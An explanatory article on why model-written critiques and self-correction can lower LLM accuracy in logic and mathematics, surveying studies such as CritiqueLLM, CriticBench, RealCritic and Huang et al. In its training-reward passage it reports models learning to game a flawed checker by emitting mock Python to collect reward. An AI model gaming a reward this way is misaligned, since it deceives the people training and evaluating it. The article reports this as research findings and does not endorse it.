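# Misleading critiques of step-by-step reasoning: why model feedback can lower accuracy in logic and mathematics

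## Reasoning chains, critiques and when a critique helps

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, one small piece at a time, after training on a large body of writing. Given a problem in logic or mathematics, current models usually write out a solution in steps before they state an answer. These steps form a *reasoning chain*, in which each step should follow from the problem and the earlier steps. In a further call, a model can write a *critique* of the chain, which is a written judgement of whether the chain is right, with a list of its flaws.

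The *solver* is the model that writes the solution. A model that judges the solution is a *critic* if the solver receives its text as feedback, and a *verifier* if its verdict is used to grade or filter solutions. The same model can write and judge a solution. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information about whether the answer is right.

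The basic loop is to solve a problem, criticise the answer and revise it, and the prompts can be quite ordinary. One set-up in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses one prompt to ask for a short answer and another to cast the model as a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic" of that answer. The critic may flag an error only if it can point to a specific factual mistake or fallacy. It must ignore style and must not write a new answer, and if it finds nothing it outputs "No errors found." In the full loop, the solver then gets the problem, its own attempt and the critique, and writes another version.

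Model critiques have a mixed record. In a 2023 experiment with CritiqueLLM, a model trained to write critiques, feedback improved results on most kinds of task but lowered scores in logic and mathematics. Even a mediocre critic was hoped to help, since checking a solution should be easier than finding one.

### Three misleading critiques

Take a small problem. A school buys 12 boxes of pencils with 15 pencils in each, and gives 4 pencils to each of its 38 pupils. How many pencils remain? A solver writes:

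1. 12 × 15 = 180, so the school has 180 pencils.
2. 38 × 4 = 152, so the pupils receive 152.
3. 180 − 152 = 28, so 28 remain.

Every step is correct. Suppose the critique reads: "Step 2 is wrong. It assumes that every pupil receives four pencils, which is not given." The problem does give this fact, so the critique is a *false alarm*, the rejection of a correct step or a correct solution. In a real example from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a verifier rejected the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle over which side counted as the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

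Next, suppose the solver mistakenly writes 38 × 4 = 142 in step 2, which makes the final answer 38. A critique that reads "Step 2 multiplies correctly and step 3 subtracts correctly" is a *missed error*. In a case from Zhou and colleagues, a verifier accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. It repeated the solver's figures without recalculating them.

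The remaining kind is harder to spot. Given the same faulty solution, the critic writes, "The answer is wrong, because 12 × 15 is 170." The verdict is right, but the critique rests on an *invented flaw*, an error that is not in the solution. Anyone who scores only verdicts will count this critique as a success. If the solver follows the critique, it changes step 1 to 170, leaves step 2 unchanged, and gets 170 − 142 = 28. This is the correct answer, but the chain now contains two errors instead of one.

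How common each kind of mistake is depends a good deal on the material. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware code, one module at a time. Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. When they rightly flagged a faulty module, which happened 1,309 times, 94% of their explanations named the real defect, and the rest were vague or described a defect that was not there. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency on Olympiad proofs, where the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

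### Four uses of a critique

Which mistake hurts more depends on what happens to the critique afterwards.

When a critique is used to revise an answer, missing an error leaves a wrong answer wrong, but a false alarm can turn a right answer into a wrong one. False alarms therefore do more harm whenever the solver is usually right. *MatSciBench* (2025) compared five models' answers to materials-science questions before and after self-correction and found that 342 answers got worse and 233 got better. When a right answer turned wrong, the main cause was a false alarm about the original answer (69.6% of cases). Self-correction did the most harm on easy questions because the models had the most right answers to lose there.

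A **grade** doesn't change the answer, but it can badly misstate how good a solver is. Suppose a solver gets 10% of a set of hard proofs right, and a verifier accepts all of those plus a fifth of the wrong ones. The measured score is 28%, almost three times the true rate. If the solver were right 90% of the time, accepting a fifth of the wrong proofs would add only two points, while rejecting a fifth of the correct ones would lower the score to 72%. Missed errors therefore distort the score most on hard problems, and false alarms distort it most on easy ones. When someone means to rely on a single proof, a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

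As a **filter**, the verifier looks at many candidate solutions to one problem, and the system submits one of those it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of success when the choice among accepted candidates is random. Let q be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The verifier then accepts any given candidate with probability s = t·q + f·(1 − q), and with N independent candidates

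chance of success = (t·q / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

More samples push the right-hand factor towards 1 but do not change t·q / s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. With q = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 (illustrative values), that ceiling is 0.53. Removing every false alarm raises it only to 0.56, whereas halving the missed errors raises it to 0.69. If the verifier never accepted a wrong candidate, the ceiling would be 1, and false alarms would only increase the number of samples needed.

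Adding judges may not solve this problem. For a third of the wrong answers that Iyengar examined on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of eight LLM judges accepted the answer. Researchers already knew of the problem from code generation, where a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigned a penalty to such wrong acceptances and found that, if the penalty is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

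The last use is as a **training reward**. In reinforcement learning, a solver writes many solutions, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal sums with a checker that was perfect except for errors they added on purpose. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and reached about the same accuracy, but later. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write mock Python code with an arbitrary number at the end, and true accuracy fell to nearly zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and similarly found that random errors in either direction mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a solver can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it.

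### Judging the chain as well as the answer

In school mathematics, the quick way to grade a solution is to compare its final answer with an answer key. This can miss errors, as in the pencil problem, where two wrong steps produced a correct 28. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort such cases into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. One is numerical coincidence, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. Another is dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, in a problem where x happens to be nonzero.

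Models seem to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning more often on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts read solutions by open models of the time that ended in the right answer. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. Stronger models do this less often, but they still do it. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only by bad reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, but 4 of those answers came from faulty chains. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27 correctly, 8 of them through faulty chains. Models also reach correct answers despite faulty steps when they reason from a supplied text. In *GRACE* (2026), 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the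 correct answer.

Researchers therefore also score the steps. A *process reward model* is trained to give each step of a solution a numerical score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on human judgements of single steps and multiplied its step scores to score the whole solution. Three steps at 0.98, 0.10 and 0.97 give about 0.095, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. Pandit and colleagues object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct. The objection applies more to models that take their step labels from final answers, as some later ones do, than to the model in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

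Critics that write in words can take a simpler test called *first-error identification*, in which they name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Asking only for the earliest step avoids disputes about whether later steps that build on an error are also wrong. In the faulty pencil solution, step 2 is clearly wrong, but people can reasonably disagree about step 3, which subtracts correctly from 180 but uses the wrong number.

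Any such test needs a score that a lazy verifier cannot inflate. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a verifier accepts all 100. Its plain accuracy is 80%, although it has caught nothing. *Balanced F1* combines the accuracy on correct items, A, with the accuracy on incorrect items, B, through their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2·A·B / (A + B).

Here A is 1 and B is 0, so the score is 0. A verifier that judges 70% of each group correctly has a lower plain accuracy of 70% but a higher balanced F1 of 0.70.

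### When feedback helps

With these pieces it is possible to work out when the loop of criticism and revision raises accuracy. Five quantities are enough:

- p, the solver's initial accuracy
- h, the share of wrong answers that the critic flags
- r, the share of those flagged wrong answers that the solver repairs
- a, the share of correct answers that the critic flags
- d, the share of those flagged correct answers that the solver spoils

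Assume that answers without a flag stay unchanged. A correct answer then survives unless the critic flags it and the solver spoils it, which happens with probability a·d. A wrong answer becomes correct only if the critic flags it and the solver repairs it, with probability h·r. Adding the two groups gives

accuracy after revision = p(1 − a·d) + (1 − p)·h·r.

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)·h·r − p·a·d. Feedback helps only if (1 − p)·h·r exceeds p·a·d. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity in terms of error rates and notes that a solver near its maximum accuracy can only lose accuracy.

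The example below uses the illustrative values h = 0.6, r = 0.5, a = 0.2 and d = 0.5, which don't come from an experiment. This critic is far better than chance, since it flags wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones. The example applies it to 1,000 answers from a strong solver and 1,000 from a weak one.

| | Strong solver, p = 0.9 | Weak solver, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 900 | 500 |
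| Correct, but flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Spoiled in revision | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong at first | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong and flagged | 60 | 300 |
| Repaired in revision | 30 | 150 |
| Correct after revision | 840 | 600 |

With the same critic and the same revision habits, the strong solver's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.84 and the weak solver's rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Critique leaves accuracy unchanged when the solver's initial accuracy is p = h·r / (h·r + a·d), which is 0.75 here.

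The condition for critique to raise accuracy becomes much harder to meet as initial accuracy nears 100%. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), the repair rate h·r must exceed the spoiling rate a·d multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a process that spoils more than one correct answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

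*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts the answers that open models repaired and spoiled when revising their own work, which gives the products h·r and a·d directly. On yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because nearly nine in ten of its initial answers were right, so it repaired 122 answers but spoiled 159. On grade-school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, but it gained 25.5 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 17.4%. The tasks differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two models, but it shows how much starting accuracy matters.

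If the rates stay constant, repeated rounds lower the strong solver's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84 to 0.80 and on towards 0.75, while the weak solver's accuracy rises towards the same value. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this convergence in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that it closely matched real accuracy curves over five rounds, in a set-up that simply asked the model the question again.

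Catching more errors also doesn't help if the critic flags more correct work too. Polat and colleagues added an extra detector to their chemistry checker and raised the share of wrong formation energies that it caught from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For one model the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, and it did not supply correct values to replace the wrong ones. An invented flaw in a written critique does similar damage, because the flag counts towards h but sends the solver to the wrong step, which lowers r.

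The worked example is weak because it gives both solvers the same four rates, and real solvers differ, even among current models. In *SIRIS* (2026), models reviewed their own judgements about flawed simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. The assumption that answers without a flag stay unchanged can also fail. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. The formula cannot describe this result, because the corrected share, h·r, can never be larger than the detected share, h. It can describe the result for GPT-3.5, which detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%.

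## CritiqueLLM: feedback that helped most tasks and hurt logic and mathematics

Critics and solvers are right more often on some kinds of task than on others. The CritiqueLLM experiment used the same solver and critics on eight kinds of task, so it gives an early view of where feedback goes wrong. In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a critic that could replace GPT-4, which researchers could use only through OpenAI's paid service. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 revision.

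The questions came from *AlignBench*, a Chinese-language test by Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023). It has 683 questions, including 92 on logical reasoning and 112 on mathematics, and Liu and colleagues made it hard by discarding the easier half of their candidates. Each question has a reference answer, which GPT-4 usually drafted and human annotators corrected. The feedback experiment had four steps:

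1. ChatGPT (the model GPT-3.5) answered the questions.
2. ChatGPT itself, GPT-4 or CritiqueLLM wrote a critique of each answer without seeing the reference.
3. ChatGPT revised its answer using the critique.
4. GPT-4 graded the original and the revised answers, this time with the reference in view. AlignBench grades run from 1 to 10, and the reference itself counts as an 8.

CritiqueLLM is a small open model, ChatGLM3-6B, that Ke and colleagues trained further on critiques by GPT-4. To get training examples for critiquing answers without a reference answer, they had GPT-4 criticise an answer with the reference in view and then rewrite the critique to remove any mention of the reference. Learning to imitate critiques written with a reference might teach a small model to name flaws it cannot find without one, although Ke and colleagues did not test for that.

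The table gives the average grades. The number of questions in each category is an inference, explained below.

| Category | Questions (inferred) | Original answers | After ChatGPT's critiques | After GPT-4's critiques | After CritiqueLLM's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 22 | 5.318 | 5.045 | 4.455 | 5.136 |
| Mathematics | 25 | 6.160 | 5.760 | 6.200 | 6.000 |
| Advanced Chinese | 16 | 6.000 | 6.063 | 6.563 | 5.315 |
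| Professional knowledge | 34 | 5.824 | 6.353 | 6.588 | 6.765 |
| Basic language tasks | 29 | 6.310 | 6.276 | 6.897 | 6.414 |
| Open-ended questions | 21 | 7.000 | 6.762 | 7.190 | 7.381 |
| Role play | 27 | 7.260 | 7.000 | 7.111 | 7.407 |
| Writing | 26 | 7.154 | 6.885 | 7.077 | 7.192 |
| Overall | 200 | 6.385 | 6.300 | 6.545 | 6.530 |

When ChatGPT revised its answers using CritiqueLLM's feedback, its overall grade rose almost as much as it did with GPT-4's feedback. Its grades rose in five of the eight categories but fell in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese, which covers the language's characters, history and culture. GPT-4's feedback lowered the logic grade much further and barely raised the mathematics grade, while ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers lowered both.

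### What the scores can support

The number of scored answers can be roughly inferred from the averages. They fit whole-number score totals if there were 200 questions, split as in the table. With 22 logic questions, for example, the averages of 5.318 and 5.136 correspond to totals of 117 and 113. These counts reproduce all four overall averages and come within 0.003 of every category average, so the inference is fairly safe.

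If the counts are right, CritiqueLLM's feedback lowered the total grade by four points in logic, from 117, and by four in mathematics, from 154. A single answer falling from 8 to 4 could cause either drop, so on their own these results are very weak evidence that critiques harm reasoning. The 19-point drop in logic after GPT-4's critiques is harder to dismiss. No answer can lose more than nine points, so at least three answers must have gotten worse.

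The gains are just as uneven. Professional knowledge, which includes subjects such as law, physics and history, gained 32 points from CritiqueLLM's feedback, while the other seven categories together lost three, for an overall gain of 29. Professional knowledge also gained 18 points when ChatGPT critiqued its own work, although those critiques lowered the total.

Logic is the only category whose grade fell after all three sets of critiques. Three drops are better evidence than one, but they are not independent because they share the same questions and original answers. Logic also had the lowest starting grade, so a high starting point cannot explain the decline.

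Results by task were more mixed than the headline result suggests. GPT-4's critiques lowered scores on role play and writing as well as logic. They raised the advanced Chinese score by about nine points, while CritiqueLLM's critiques lowered that score by about eleven. The harm therefore can't be explained simply by whether a task involved reasoning.

Another problem is that GPT-4 was involved at nearly every stage. It was one of the critics, wrote CritiqueLLM's training data, drafted the reference answers and graded the results. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators tend to prefer text from their own base model. Here ChatGPT wrote all the graded answers, so this bias could affect the grades only indirectly, for instance if ChatGPT adopted points from GPT-4's critiques and GPT-4 then gave higher scores to answers containing them. This could inflate the gains from GPT-4's feedback,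 but it can't easily explain a large loss.

The grader doesn't seem to have been especially poor at logic or mathematics either. Liu and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's grades and human grades favored the same answer in 79% of pairwise comparisons for logic and 77% for mathematics, compared with 70% for writing and 68% for open-ended questions.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control in which ChatGPT revised its answers without a critique. Some of the damage may come from the revision itself, since a model can break a sound deduction by rewriting it, even if the critique was harmless. A grade on a ten-point scale may also fall because the explanation got worse while the conclusion stayed the same.

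### Why the critiques misled

Ke and colleagues inspected the error cases by hand and concluded that CritiqueLLM had given misleading critiques of the reasoning in the answers. They don't say how many cases they read, or how many of the mistakes were false alarms, missed errors or invented flaws. Their explanation is plausible and fits the drop in logic performance after GPT-4's critiques, but they give it only in a short remark about CritiqueLLM's failures and report no measurements to support it.

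GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at solving logic problems, but GPT-3.5's logic grade still fell by almost a full point when it used GPT-4's critiques. In AlignBench's own results, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 7.66 on logic when it answered the questions itself, against 5.02 for GPT-3.5.

Ke and colleagues add that evaluating reasoning chains is still hard "even for GPT-4", and they cite earlier work by Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*. That work came out before GPT-4 did, so it cannot support the part about GPT-4. It does show what made automatic checking difficult at the time. ROSCOE is a set of 18 metrics that score a chain from 0 to 1, most of them without a reference solution, and they fall into four groups:

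- Semantic alignment compares each step with the sentences of the problem, to find steps that have no basis in it.
- Semantic similarity compares whole texts, or steps with each other, to find repetition and invented material.
- Logical inference uses a model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences.
- Language coherence measures how fluent and grammatical the steps are.

None of these metrics checks the reasoning itself. Golovneva and colleagues give an example in which a woman from Virginia is visiting the city with the famous market "where they throw the fish", and the question is whether she will be near the Pacific Ocean that weekend. GPT-3 answered no, saying such a market could be anywhere in the world. Most of its sentences are fluent and close to the wording of the problem, but it failed to infer that the market is in Seattle.

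To test the ROSCOE metrics, Golovneva and colleagues damaged correct chains, for example by removing a step or changing a number. They measured success with Somers' D, which is the probability that a metric scores a random flawed chain worse than a random sound one, minus the probability that it scores the sound one worse. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. On three mathematics datasets with artificial errors, the best metrics reached between 0.88 and 0.99.

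They then tested the metrics on chains that models had written and five experts had annotated. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the best value was 0.64, which means that, ignoring ties, the flawed chain got the worse score in about 82% of pairs. This overstates how well the metrics generally did, because it is the best result across several metrics and all types of error. The contradiction metrics, which come closest to checking logic, reached only 0.35. A multiplication error need not contradict any other sentence, so these metrics may have nothing to detect.

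Thresholds were also a problem. Within one dataset, scores usually separated sound chains from damaged ones well, but a cut-off that found repeated steps in one dataset would have rejected almost every chain in another, including the sound ones. A metric can therefore rank chains well and still produce many false alarms when its score is used to judge whether a chain is sound. LLM critics replaced these metrics partly because they can follow an argument and explain what is wrong with it, but their explanations introduced the new problem of invented flaws.

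### How the effect varies between kinds of task

A larger test, *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), soon gave a better comparison of tasks. It contained 3,825 answers written by eight models to questions from 15 datasets, which cover mathematics, common sense, code, symbolic puzzles and algorithmic exercises. About half the answers were wrong. Lin and colleagues asked 17 models to solve the questions themselves, judge the existing answers, and correct them using their own critiques.

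The table compares two of these models, with a few worked examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Kind of task | Existing answers | GPT-3.5 solving alone | GPT-3.5 correcting | GPT-4 solving alone | GPT-4 correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.5 | 56.9 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Code | 37.1 | 68.3 | 61.9 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| Symbolic puzzles | 65.5 | 86.8 | 71.8 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
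| Algorithmic exercises | 66.0 | 90.4 | 58.2 | 94.7 | 77.7 |
| Common sense | 56.0 | 46.4 | 44.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |

Mathematics and code make the fairest comparison because the existing answers were about equally good in both. In code, GPT-3.5 closed 79% of the gap between the existing answers and its own solving ability, but in mathematics it closed only 36%. GPT-4, the stronger model, closed 105% and 85%, so the difference remained but was much smaller.

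The algorithmic exercises ask a model to count listed objects or to repeat a phrase several times while dropping certain words. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them by itself. When it had to criticise and correct existing answers, only 58% were right afterwards, fewer than before the corrections. GPT-4 scored 17 percentage points lower when correcting answers than when solving the problems itself. Seeing a wrong answer evidently misled both models on problems they could usually solve.

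Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a task depends on details or on logic. They argue that a wrong answer easily misleads a model on tasks full of details, such as counting, but less easily on tasks with logical structure, by which they mean code. Mathematics depends on both, and there they found that correction helped only models that could solve more than 41% of the problems themselves, whereas in code a model only had to be better than the existing answers.

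This account fits code and counting reasonably well, but not the results on AlignBench, where feedback did the most harm in the category called logical reasoning. AlignBench's logic questions are deductive and commonsense puzzles in prose, so "logic" refers to very different material in the two tests. Correction also lowered accuracy on common sense, from 56.0% to 43.5% averaged over the models, while in mathematics it raised average accuracy from 33.5% to 37.1%. The original mathematics answers were much worse, so correction had fewer right answers to spoil.

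To test how much of the damage comes from changing right answers, Lin and colleagues used an *oracle label*, the true answer, to decide whether each answer needed revision. With ordinary correction, average accuracy across all tasks fell from 48.4% to 46.5%. When the models corrected only wrong answers, it rose to 55.1%. Four of the six strongest models still did worse than when they solved the problems from scratch, so for them protecting right answers removed only part of the harm. GPT-4 did about equally well either way.

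GPT-4 also judged the existing mathematics answers well. Its F1 score for finding wrong answers was 92.6, against 62.0 for GPT-3.5 and 57.1 for random guessing. This F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were wrong with the share of wrong answers that the critic flagged, so it differs from balanced F1. GPT-4 had helped to check the labels, which may have raised its score slightly. Its high score contrasts with the losses on AlignBench. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues scored only the verdict, which can be right even when the reasons for it are bad.

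### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that human evaluators read critiques from CriticBench and found that 81.3% had the right verdict, but that nearly a third of those were of low quality. Tang and colleagues therefore ignored the verdict and scored each critique by whether its corrected solution was right. They adjusted the prompt and added a check on the output to stop models from solving the problem from scratch.

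Their test has five mathematics datasets, from school problems to Olympiad level, and three multiple-choice datasets: ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams). Five of the six models were ordinary LLMs from 2024. The sixth, o1-mini, was an early *reasoning model* from OpenAI, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

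In one part of the test, each model criticised and corrected its own solutions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with a simple average for the five mathematics sets.

| Model | Mathematics (average) | ARC | GPQA | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.6 | −1.1 | −10.5 | −9.2 |
| Mistral Large | +0.5 | −1.5 | −4.8 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.2 | −1.9 | −9.4 | −11.0 |
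| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −35.6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.2 | −3.0 | −10.0 | −17.4 |
| o1-mini | +11.6 | +19.4 | −23.1 | −28.0 |

For the five ordinary models, self-critique changed little in mathematics and hurt results most on the science questions. The CritiqueLLM scores suggest nearly the opposite pattern, with professional knowledge gaining most. Tang and colleagues think specialised subjects may make self-critique harder. They may be right, but the 35.6-point fall for a model specialised in mathematics is large enough to suggest that the prompt or the multiple-choice format also contributed.

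o1-mini was the only model whose average over all eight datasets rose, by 3.3 points, but the rise depended on two datasets where its first attempts were oddly poor. It started at 20.1% on College Math, where every other model scored at least 40%, and at 68.1% on ARC, where the others scored at least 86%. Self-critique brought it to roughly their level on both. Without these two datasets, its average change is −2.9 points, slightly worse than Mistral Large's −2.1 and only a little better than Qwen2.5-72B's −3.6.

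Its gains on harder mathematics are more convincing. Its score rose from 81.3% to 91.4% on the MATH dataset and from 49.4% to 55.8% on OlympiadBench, and both starting scores were already among the best. It also kept its improvement over repeated rounds of critique, while Llama, Mistral and the mathematics version of Qwen steadily got worse.

The difference is clearer in the other part of the test, where the models criticised and corrected solutions by other models. Half of these solutions were right. Tang and colleagues chose difficult ones, preferring wrong solutions from strong models and right ones from weak models, whose steps are often muddled. On both GSM8K and MATH, all five ordinary models did worse when correcting another model's solution than when solving the problems alone. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 84.6% on GSM8K and from 76.5% to 68.3% on MATH. o1-mini improved on both, from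 89.0% to 93.8% on GSM8K and from 81.3% to 85.1% on MATH.

On OlympiadBench, about 50% of the solutions the models received were correct. GPT-4o's corrections lowered that share to 45.3%, while o1-mini's raised it to 57.3%. So in mathematics o1-mini could use another model's work, while the older models were more often misled by it. This advantage did not extend to GPQA, where o1-mini got 56.3% of the questions right alone, 44.7% when it corrected other models' answers, and 33.2% when it corrected its own.

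## Self-correction without outside feedback: school mathematics and planning puzzles

In the CritiqueLLM experiment, one model often criticised another. A simpler test has one model review its own answers to problems with known solutions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this test and gave intrinsic self-correction its name. They used three prompts in one conversation:

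1. Solve the problem and explain the reasoning.
2. "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."
3. "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer."

A second round repeated the last two prompts. The main tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each). GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions in GSM8K and 1,221 in CommonSenseQA. To save money, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B (an open model from Meta) answered random samples of 200 questions from each test.

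### With and without an answer key

Earlier studies had reported large gains from similar prompts, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used oracle labels (the known correct answers) to stop revision once an answer was right. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with oracle labels and then without them, when the model decides whether to keep its answer.

| Test | Model | First answer | Up to two rounds, oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
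|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-2 | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4-Turbo | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | Llama-2 | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

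GPT-4 initially solved 191 of 200 GSM8K problems. Self-correction with oracle labels raised this to 195, so it repaired four of its nine wrong answers. Self-correction without labels lowered the total to 178, so GPT-4 must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones, or 17 if it again repaired four. Llama-2 fell from 124 right answers to 73 without labels, so it changed at least 51 right answers to wrong ones, about two in five.

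GPT-3.5 had only about 16 fewer right answers on GSM8K after self-correction, even though it changed more than 300 answers. It kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. Some changes replaced one wrong answer with another, and slightly more of the rest went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Oracle labels hide this harm because the model never revises a right answer. The loss term in the formula for when feedback helps becomes zero, so accuracy can't fall however bad the critiques are. The labels also reveal which answers are wrong, which helps even without critiques. On CommonSenseQA, a program that crossed out each rejected option and guessed again at random would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds, not far below the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its critiques. For GPT-4, the same guessing would give 91%, which is higher than the 85.5% that GPT-4 reached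 with its critiques.

GPT-3.5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one when it reviewed its solution to a GSM8K problem. The problem was to find how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but its review wrongly identified a mistake. The review calculated the same cost of $2.50 per day, then multiplied it by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30 days, and gave a new answer of $37.50.

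A prompt that asks for problems encourages false alarms like this, so Huang and colleagues also tried neutral wordings. The table's results for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 come from a prompt that began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." With the mildest prompt, which only asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a loss of one answer, and Llama-2 ended at 41.5%. No wording raised accuracy on either test. The evidence of harm is therefore strong for Llama-2 and fairly strong for GPT-4, but the GPT-4-Turbo results show little more than a lack of benefit.

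Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's first answer is already its best response to the problem, and that a review prompt adds no information and can only lead the model away from that answer. This explanation is incomplete, because taking a vote among several of a model's answers also adds no outside information, yet it improves accuracy a lot.

### Two controls for later studies

Self-correction calls the model several times, so a fair test gives a simpler method the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's solutions and revise. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. Three copies scored 83.2% after one round of debate, which takes six responses, and 83.0% after two rounds, which take nine. Majority voting scored 85.3% with six independent answers and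 88.2% with nine. The original debate study compared debate with a vote over only three answers, which scored 82.5%, so debate looked slightly better. Matching the number of responses still slightly favours debate, because it leaves out the extra computation each copy needs to read the others' solutions.

The other control is to state the full task in the first prompt. In one experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and self-correction raised the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. The researchers didn't clearly require all the words in the first prompt, but in the review prompt they asked which ones were missing. Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, and GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first try. Self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

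Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned this second control into a general rule. To show that a model improves its own answers, a study must start from the *best-possible initial response*, which draws on everything the correction step can use. For example, the comparison is unfair if a model may search the web only while correcting, because the model could have searched before answering. Kamoi and colleagues applied the rule to work published up to May 2024. They found no reliable success from prompting alone, except on tasks that suit self-correction unusually well, such as questions whose answer is a list of items the model can check one by one. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training to self-correct. They concluded that the bottleneck was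 producing the feedback rather than using it.

### Puzzles with a sound checker

Some puzzles allow a direct test of that conclusion, because a short program can check any proposed solution without error. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used one such puzzle, graph colouring, in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. The task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Even when finding a colouring is hard, a program can check one by looking at each connection in turn.

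In one experiment, GPT-4 tried to colour 100 networks of 10 to 17 points so that no two connected points shared a colour. With one attempt each, it coloured 16 correctly. When it could criticise its colourings and try again for up to 15 rounds, only one final answer was correct. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point on 40 of the networks, but in 39 of those cases it wrongly claimed that connected points shared a colour and replaced the colouring with a worse one. The remaining correct colouring came in the last round, after which there was no more criticism.

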